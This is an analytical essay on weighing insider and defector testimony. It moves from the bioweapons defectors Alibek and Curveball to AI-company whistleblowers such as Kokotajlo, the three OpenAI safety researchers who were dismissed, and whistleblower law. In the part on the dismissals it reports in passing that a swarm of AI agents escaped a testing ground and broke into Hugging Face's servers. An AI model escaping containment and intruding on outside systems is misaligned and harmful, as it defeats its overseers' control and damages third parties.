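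Alibek said that his focus had been scientific and that he wanted to raise awareness of biological terrorism. He may have been sincere, but he was also selling protection against the danger he warned of, and anyone weighing his later warnings should allow for that.

Alibek's income from consulting, his memoir and contracts cannot by itself discredit what he told American debriefers in 1992, because it came later. Like most defectors, he had other reasons to seem valuable that year, but other evidence supports much of what he said then about Biopreparat. The timing also counts against a purely financial explanation of his mistakes about Iraq. Bailey's recollection suggests that Alibek already believed in an Iraqi smallpox threat when he was talking to intelligence officers in private. He probably didn't form that belief for money, though money may have given him a reason to keep repeating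 it.

Alibek's listeners had their own reasons to welcome his testimony. Thomas Monath, who led a group advising the CIA on biological attacks, said that Alibek drove much of the concern about smallpox and that the September 2001 attacks "amplified" his information. Bill McCollum, a Florida congressman, gave copies of *Biohazard* to colleagues and administration officials. Douglas Lovelace of the US Army War College wrote in the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years, with virtually no analysis of the threat. Leitenberg found that over the same period, official estimates of the number of countries with offensive biological weapons programs fell by a quarter to a third from a peak of 13.

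Leitenberg was arguing that officials exaggerated the danger, so he is not a neutral judge of the mood. But an audience like this affects what the public hears from a witness, even if his story never changes. Anyone arguing for a larger budget had little use for Alibek's statements in the prologue to *Biohazard* that the danger from Soviet weapons work has "sharply diminished" and that Russia has destroyed its stockpile.

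### How Curveball differed

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, received through a foreign intelligence service that refused to let Americans debrief him. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a US presidential inquiry, describes how his story collapsed. He said his office had begun the secret project in 1995, but his supervisors told investigators that he had lost his job there that year. He said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time. A six-foot wall blocked the route he said the trailers used. The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had fabricated his reports, probably in the hope of permanent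 asylum.

Alibek's known errors seem to come from stating hearsay or guesses as firmly as things he had seen. Nobody can rule out that he sometimes knew better, but the errors can be explained without assuming that he did. Unlike Curveball, who invented his own presence at the events he described, Alibek did hold his posts. He also usually tells readers who gave him a story, whether a general, a visiting colonel or a colleague from Sverdlovsk, which a fabricator would have good reason to hide.

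The two cases share a bad argument. CIA analysts knew about the wall as early as 2001 and speculated that the Iraqis had put it up to deceive American satellites. Alibek defended his Sverdlovsk date by suggesting that the KGB had changed the records. Governments do hide weapons and forge documents, so such explanations are sometimes correct. But they need evidence of their own, because otherwise a believer can treat any contrary fact as a sign of concealment.

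Curveball's story also seemed to have more support than it did. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, although the others had supplied only one report each. One of them later recanted, and the Defense Department had already issued a notice that another was a fabricator. An internal CIA memorandum said that American contractors had replicated the design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that apparently nobody had produced more than a set of drawings.

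### Testing a single claim

The WMD Commission said that field officers should confirm that a source has the access he claims and examine his reliability and motives, while analysts should ask whether his reports are consistent, technically plausible and believable for someone in his position. Combined with Alibek's record, these checks yield six tests. They work best on one claim at a time, since judging Alibek as wholly reliable or unreliable would mean either accepting his claim about Iraqi smallpox or rejecting his account of the Soviet anthrax plants.

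| Test | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Was the witness in a position to know this? | High rank in one agency may give no view of another |
| Basis | Did he do it, see it, read it, hear it or infer it? | After some years he may no longer remember which |
| Independent corroboration | Does other evidence support it without deriving from him or from the same rumor? | Several reports may have one origin |
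| Physical plausibility | Could it have happened this way, given the site, the weather and the engineering? | A workable design may never have left the drawing board |
| Incentive | What did he stand to gain when he said it? | True statements can pay as well as false ones |
| Consistency over time | Has the claim changed, and did new evidence prompt the change? | Liars can be consistent, and honest people revise their views |

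An example with invented numbers shows why the basis and independence of testimony matter so much. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. We update the odds by multiplying them by how many times more likely the testimony would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose this factor is 3 for hearsay and 18 for firsthand testimony.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
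|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One hearsay report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A second hearsay report, independent of the first | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| A second hearsay report that repeats the same rumor | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Firsthand testimony alone | 18 to 9 | 67% |

Even with a firsthand witness, there is a one-in-three chance that the claim is false, because it was unlikely to begin with. The factor of 18 also applies only if the witness really was there. His access has to be established first, because Curveball claimed firsthand knowledge too. An incentive to make the claim lowers the factor. If a witness would make the same statement whether or not it was true, the factor is 1 and his testimony doesn't change the odds.

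Readers can easily mistake a repeated rumor for new evidence. PBS Frontline attributes the account of the missing filter at Sverdlovsk to its interview with Alibek. Infection Control Today, a trade publication, states as fact that a faulty filter caused the leak and credits both Meselson's investigation and Alibek's accounts, but Meselson's team had not identified any cause. The filter story in *Biohazard*, on the Frontline website and in the trade press comes only from Alibek, who was in Siberia at the time of the leak.

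## What does the case teach about insiders at AI companies?

Employees of AI companies have warned for years that their employers take too many risks. Comparing them with Alibek is only an analogy, because these companies are not secret weapons programs and sell their products to the public. But their testimony, like his, can be hard to judge because the same person may, in one interview, describe what he saw, repeat what colleagues said and predict what will happen next.

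### What one insider saw, heard and predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. That June he helped organize an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from current and former employees of leading AI companies. A New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald covers the letter and includes all three kinds of statement from him.

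| Kind of statement | What Kokotajlo said | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | OpenAI's exit papers threatened his shares if he criticized the company | The papers themselves |
| Heard | Microsoft tested a new model in India without a safety board's approval | The board's records, Microsoft's logs, the people who told him |
| Predicted | A 50 percent chance by 2027 of AI that can do anything a human can, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity | Time, and his record on earlier forecasts |

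The claim about the exit papers held up. The news site Vox had already reported on them, and OpenAI promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it, though it said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo's own shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and he was prepared to lose them by refusing to sign. Alibek, by contrast, made money from the threat he described. A witness who accepts such a loss is probably sincere, but Kokotajlo could still be mistaken about what Microsoft had done in India.

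An insider's remark can combine a forecast with a claim about the present. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an insider who put a risk from AI at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan for getting AI that is far more capable than humans to do what people intend. The percentage is a forecast, but other researchers at the company could confirm or deny that there is no plan yet.

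### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, with procedures that Microsoft dates to 2021. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Someone had told him that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Like Alibek on Sverdlovsk, he was describing another organization's conduct from a distance, but the article made clear that he was passing on what he had heard.

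Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In February 2023 the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, but did not say what it was testing there two years later. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations", noting that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. This was reasonable in June 2024, when the choice was between hearsay and an on-the-record denial from the company that had run the test.

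One piece of public evidence did not depend on Kokotajlo. Fortune (2023) had reported that a user in India complained about Microsoft's chatbot months before the new Bing made headlines. The chatbot had told the user, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The exchange supports the claim that Bing was behaving strangely, but it does not show which model was running or who had approved the test.

Microsoft later changed its account. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the company has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation, as reported there, does not address the missing approval.

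The evidence on approval comes mainly from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews and concluded that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's account of an employee who took aside Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said it "was kind of completely ignored". These accounts may not be independent of Kokotajlo's. McCauley learned of the breach from an employee, and Hilton signed the 2024 letter with Kokotajlo, so all three could have heard the same story inside OpenAI.

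Kokotajlo was right about the model and probably right about the approval. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict him, because the board could have reviewed it before the public launch in 2023 without reviewing the 2022 test. The board's minutes could settle the matter.

The tests for Alibek's testimony also apply to denials. Microsoft had far better access to the facts than Kokotajlo did, but it had a reason to deny them. Colleagues may simply have given Shaw bad information, in which case the denial was hearsay too.

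### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) gives the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

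Chan (2026) reports in an Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers.

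Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak may have broken a rule while doing work OpenAI had assigned him, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because the work was inconvenient. He knows what he sent to METR and what his managers told him, but he can only infer why they acted. The managers know their own reasons, though they have an interest in describing them favorably.

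Investigators could settle much of this from records:

- the messages and files that went to METR, and the logs of who opened them
- the agreement on what METR was allowed to see
- the policy in force when the researchers shared the material
- the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who shared similar material

METR could also say what it received, unless its agreement forbids that. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if the files plainly fell outside METR's permitted access, while the researchers' explanation would look much stronger if other employees had routinely sent such files without punishment. In its statements up to 9 October, OpenAI had not said what information it meant.

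The three researchers are not three independent witnesses to OpenAI's motive, because they wrote one letter together and presumably compared notes. But an investigator could question them separately, and each has firsthand knowledge of their own dismissal.

### Doubting insiders can also be a mistake

Western governments underestimated the Soviet program before 1989, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to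 eighteen.

Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

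Forecasters did better in 2025 than readers of Todd's summary might think. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for that year was close on most of the tests it checked. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. Their one big miss was again an underestimate, by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. Todd's ranking also covers a period of unusually fast progress, so anyone inclined to expect that would have scored well.

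Todd's finding still counts against dismissing company leaders as salesmen. They had a financial reason to promise a lot, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no such reason. Discounting their forecasts slightly would have worked better than ignoring them.

Todd's comparison is less informative about insiders who predict disaster, because it mostly measured how fast AI improved, not how much harm it did. Kokotajlo has forecast the speed of progress well. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate of catastrophe depends on politics as well as technology, since governments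 and companies can respond to danger. His record therefore supports that estimate much less than it supports his forecasts of AI capabilities.

### Where the comparison with Alibek fails

Like Alibek, insiders at AI companies work under secrecy, see only part of their organization, and have something to gain or lose by what they say. But outsiders have far better ways to check their claims. Anyone can test a released AI model, whereas foreign inspectors never entered the Soviet military sites. Companies also keep logs and messages that could confirm a date or an approval. There are more potential witnesses, too. The *New Yorker* investigation drew on more than 100 interviews, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas found about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists willing to talk.

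These advantages have limits. The companies hold the logs, and testing a model cannot show whether its maker followed its own rules before release. Even expert testers sometimes lack access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on an OpenAI model, so the public had only the company's word that they worked. The companies also lack strong internal checks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and gave seven of them a zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

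Alibek could speak freely in America, and people paid to hear his warnings, while an AI employee who holds company shares and has signed a confidentiality agreement has more reason to keep quiet. Silence from a company's staff is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong, and the few who do speak may not be typical of their colleagues.

### What whistleblower law can and cannot do

The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who advised the 2024 letter's signatories without charge, pointed out that whistleblower protections typically covered reports of illegal activity. An AI company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

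California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no crime. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but not proof. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

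The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who happens to notice a problem. It also covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee in Korbak's position could not rely on these provisions for what he told METR, even if all of it was true and important.

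Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report AI dangers or violations of federal law to regulators, to Congress, or within their company. Employers could not make workers waive these rights by contract. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court.

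Such laws make it safer to report a danger, but someone still has to check whether the report is true. An attorney general's office that received Kokotajlo's claim about India would have needed the power to obtain the safety board's minutes and staff who could understand Microsoft's logs.

### Insider reports and AI agreements

If governments ever agree to limit the development of powerful AI, they would need ways to detect cheating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. People could reveal a hidden data center with no monitored chips, and the chip-based layers would still work if every employee stayed silent.

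The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but Pasechnik's defection provided some of the information that inspectors might have gathered. An insider at an AI company could be similarly useful by naming a building, a date or a computing project that inspectors could check against power use and chip records.

Secrecy would make insider reports less useful where governments most needed them. In a program as compartmentalized as the Soviet one, an engineer could help train a forbidden model without knowing its purpose or total size. Employees of a state project could also face prison for talking. A rival government could send in a fabricator with a false report to force an intrusive search. Inspectors would need the right to question an informant directly, which the foreign intelligence service handling Curveball denied to the Americans.
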